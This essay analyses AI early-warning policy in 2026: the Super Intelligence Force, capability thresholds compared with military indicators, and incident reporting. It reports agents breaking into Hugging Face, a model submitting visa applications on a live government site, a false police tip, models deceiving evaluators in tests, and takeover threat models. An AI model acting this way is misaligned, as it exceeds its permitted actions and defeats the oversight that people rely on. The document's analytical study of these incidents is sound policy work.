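In October 2026 President Trump created a body with much better access to leaders, the Super Intelligence Force. He announced it on 4 October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Clayton chairs the force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the announcement reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

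N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian article based on Politico's copy of the charter, reports that the force will propose ways for government and business to prepare for threats. The force will also write a report on AI risks, covering civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force will consider whether developers should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches.

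Warning is only part of its job. Trump also told it to keep the United States ahead in AI, and Clayton said that "the risk of not being first is high." A body with both purposes may hesitate to issue a warning that would slow American developers.

The Super Intelligence Force has little power of its own. Its charter limits it to strengthening the federal response under existing authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. The Justice Department has since announced its own task force to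 organise its AI cases and work with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Ferguson can act against a company through the FTC, so the group's leaders have more power in their other posts than they do as a group.

Those posts also take up their time. Michael leads the committee on incident reporting, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure and Ferguson the one on law enforcement, while Clayton is trying to rebuild ODNI. Reports of the charter mention outside advisers, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but no permanent staff or budget. The Watch Committee was in a similar position before the National Indications Center opened. The force must also reconcile what *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) calls "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Seeking agreement among them could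 dilute the force's judgments, as critics said it did at the Watch Committee.

The force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day term, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The term would end on 12 February 2027, although Wiles can extend it or move the work to another agency. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the president's science advisers will study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models on the force's behalf.

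On 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met six companies that had signed a safety accord with him in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December and to adopt minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

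The officials and companies also repeated a government assessment that recent AI discoveries affecting cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". This may be correct, but like the Watch Committee's finding of no attack "in the near future", it does not rule out a serious threat, which need not be immediate or widespread. The government also chose to restate this judgment jointly with companies it is supposed to watch.

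### A capability threshold as an indicator

One of the best-known thresholds comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model reaches this threshold when it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The table compares the threshold, under Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, with an indicator from a military list.

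| Step | Military indicator | Anthropic's weapons threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | An enemy staff has decided on war | Someone wants to build a weapon with the model's help |
| What the watchers observe | Preparations such as the recall of reservists | The model's results in tests |
| Who judges | Analysts from several agencies | The company's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
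| What a match means | An attack is more likely | The model could give dangerous help |
| What happens next | Leaders decide | The company applies safeguards it has already specified |

Testers can put the same question to a model a thousand times, or change one word and try again, whereas an intelligence service cannot rerun an enemy's mobilisation. But a test shows only what a model can do under the conditions of the test. Whether anybody will use the model to build a weapon depends on people the company may know nothing about. The threshold therefore resembles the 1968 judgment that Soviet forces were ready to enter Czechoslovakia, which left open whether they would.

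The path from observation to action is shorter than it was for the Watch Committee, because one company observes, judges and acts without having to get a memorandum to a president. But the company also wants to sell the model, whereas a warning analyst who reported Soviet preparations did not lose money if the government believed him. A company can also rewrite its threshold when the consequences become inconvenient, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the change was justified. Outside testers such as the British institute can check the results, but the company still decides how to respond to them.

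A test also stops separating dangerous models from the rest once most new models pass it, just as a Soviet squadron in the Mediterranean stopped being an indication once it was there all year.

### Findings that a danger "cannot be ruled out"

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with the safeguards for this threshold, although it had not established that the model had reached it. The company had ruled this out for earlier models but said it could no longer do so. In one test, volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic added filters against questions about weapons and tightened security around the files needed to run the model.

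Leaders have usually found early, ambiguous warnings like this one easy to set aside. The company acted because it had decided beforehand how it would respond, and that response still allowed it to sell the model. If the planned response had been to cancel the release, the people judging the same evidence might have found it much less convincing.

Such alarms are also likely to be premature more often than false, at least about ability, because AI models have kept improving, whereas an enemy may give up its plan for war. Suppose models' scores on a test of dangerous ability rise by 2 points a month, the danger begins at 50, and the test may be wrong by 10 points either way. A company that acts as soon as it cannot rule out the danger will act at a score of 40, on average five months before the danger begins. If progress becomes twice as fast, acting at 40 gives only two and a half months'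 notice. To keep five months' notice, the company must act at 30 and accept a longer period of precautions that seem unnecessary.

Later tests can show whether the company was right about the model's abilities, but not whether the safeguards prevented an attack. A year without an attack therefore proves little, just as it did after a mobilisation.

The phrase will also lose value if companies attach it to every new model, just as routine disagreement weakened the Israeli devil's advocate unit. A company could avoid this by estimating how likely the model is to have the ability and stating which further result would settle the question.

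### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The break-in mattered for warning because researchers had argued for years that such systems might pursue a goal in ways nobody had authorised.

Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the American testing center from 2024 to 2026, thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. According to the introduction to his lectures (Christiano 2026, in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*), it lacked two main elements, seeing humans as obstacles and the ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences, but military warning analysts seldom had anything so useful, because an enemy doesn't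 usually carry out part of its surprise attack a year in advance.

A small incident should change an estimate of AI risk more when it matches specific details of a warning. Suppose an official gives a 5 per cent chance to a catastrophic loss of control within ten years. Minor escapes from tests would be 95 per cent likely if the catastrophe were coming and 60 per cent likely if it were not, so one escape would raise the estimate only to about 8 per cent. An incident that included several steps the warning had described in advance might be 50 per cent likely before a catastrophe and 10 per cent likely otherwise. That incident would raise the estimate from 5 to about 21 per cent. The figures are invented, but the difference between the results is a reason for people who give warnings about AI to write down in advance what a partial confirmation would look like. If they identify the resemblance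 only afterwards, they are open to Chan's criticism of studies that look back from a known surprise.

Attention to such warnings has clearly grown since the summer, but it is harder to find new money or binding rules.

| | Before July 2026 | From July to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Summits, expert reports and a 2023 statement on extinction risk | A presidential task force and a prominent election issue |
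| Budgets | Modest public funding for testing institutes | No published budget for the task force |
| Binding federal rules | A reporting duty from October 2023 to January 2025 | No new duty |
| Binding state rules | A California law requiring reports of critical incidents | Orders to speed up two California laws on outside checks |
| Voluntary measures | Company thresholds and testing agreements | The White House accord and guidance on incidents |

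The federal reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden, which required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results. Trump revoked the order on returning to office. In this respect, developers' federal obligations were lighter after the break-in than two years before it.

The break-in was one of several reasons for the greater attention. In September OpenAI revealed six more worrying incidents and a framework for reporting them (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer 2026) describes how quickly officials reacted. The Super Intelligence Force told developers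 to disclose incidents immediately, and within days it asked Michael to design a reporting process. NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance the day after the Force's first meeting.

The November elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, are weaker evidence than they appear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But the question asked about AI and data centers together, and many people oppose data centers because of rising electricity costs and may never have heard of Hugging Face.

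California Governor Gavin Newsom has gone further than Washington. In November he released recommendations for compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting and a state power to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the legislature adopts them, AI warnings will have led to binding action on a scale that warnings before July did not.

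### Which lessons transfer

Military warning staffs learned to limit their warnings because leaders soon tired of them. That practice needs adjusting for AI, because reporting fewer incidents would discard the field's best evidence. The new federal guidance covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, and near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Specialists should see as many of these reports as possible, but the president should not. A staff could study a hundred reports and send him one warning, like Colby's Alert Memoranda, when they showed a pattern.

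To do this, a staff needs the reports, and companies hold most of them. In another episode that Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The Watch Committee had trouble getting secrets even from agencies of its own government. A government body watching private companies is in a weaker position unless the law requires the companies to report.

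Companies also have reason to keep quiet, because a candid report could help someone sue or prosecute them. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent, reports that the force has urged agencies to limit liability for companies that report critical incidents. That could bring in more reports, but would also weaken the incentive to prevent incidents. A narrower rule could protect companies from penalties for late or embarrassing disclosures while leaving them liable for the damage.

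Some evidence of AI risk never shows up as an incident. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies disclose what role AI plays in building new models. These disclosures would give outsiders a long-range indicator, because capabilities could grow much faster if AI did most of this work.

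The lesson about agreed responses transfers best to AI. A developer controls the model, so it can add a filter or stop a test within hours and without provoking a foreign army. Companies already use thresholds to connect a finding to a response. Governments have nothing comparable, and proposals to name someone responsible for responding to military warnings would apply here too. Michael is responsible for getting early warnings from developers, but the force has not publicly named anyone who must act on them or said what that person would do.

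Direct access to leaders is worth protecting, but for AI the leader who can act first is often a company's chief executive. Testers therefore need a route to the company's board as well as to the government. The Super Intelligence Force has a direct line to the president, which Charles Allen lacked in 1990. But Trump created the force by announcement and can close it the same way. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. A law would give a monitoring body more protection, although Gabbard's treatment of the Foreign Malign Influence Center shows that a law may not be enough.

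AI forecasts should be easier to score than war warnings were. A staff could forecast whether a model will pass a certain test by June, or how many control incidents companies will report, and check the results within months. The Brier score, a common measure, is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If seven of ten events happen, a staff that gave each a 70 per cent chance scores 0.21, one that gave each 30 per cent scores 0.37, and one that gave each 50 per cent scores 0.25.

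Such a record could not include many prominent AI warnings. Christiano is said to believe that uncontrolled AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027. If they don't, he will not have been wrong, because he said only that they could. He also estimates that the odds of a takeover are roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can, which they may not do. Both statements may be reasonable, but a leader deciding how far to trust him would learn more from his forecasts of smaller events.

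However, a good record may not stay informative for long. *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all recently released new models as of 19 November. The force's report, due in February, could describe models that their developers have already replaced. A staff that judged last year's models well has shown some skill, but it may be relying on tests that no longer work. This favours short, frequent reports, even though readers of the weekly Watch Report found it dull.

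AI risk also need not begin with a hostile government's decision. Harm can be accidental, so there may be no order to intercept and no mobilisation to photograph. In Breznitz's terms, an AI model is only partly a naive danger, meaning one that, like a storm, does not stage false alarms. Wasinger and Yang (2026) note in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that advanced models have tried to deceive evaluators in controlled tests. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, a good result is no more reassuring than Egypt's announced exercise in 1973. Testers would then need to watch how models behave in ordinary use, and the companies again hold those records.

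### The objection that response is missing

Critics of the government's approach argue that officials have already had plenty of warning. Meta's head of AI wrote this autumn that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari asked in reply how many more AI engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated their industry, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

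Public opinion gives her some support. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He describes Trump as the obstacle, since Trump opposes binding regulation and can veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted to override, 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives would have to join them. Better warning might persuade a few of those Republicans, but Trump has heard the main warnings and disagrees about the remedy.

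The objection is strong when applied to Congress and the president, but weaker for the companies and agencies that have to deal with particular incidents, because they cannot respond to an event they have not detected. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false police tip. A shutdown power like the one proposed in California would also depend on somebody telling the state in time that a model was dangerous.

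If the critics are right, though, the milestones of 3 December deal mainly with the less serious shortage. Companies will appoint internal teams, hire auditors, set standards for their controls and have board committees review their compliance. These steps should make it more likely that someone notices a dangerous model, but none of the announced milestones specifies what the company or the government must do when an auditor reports one.
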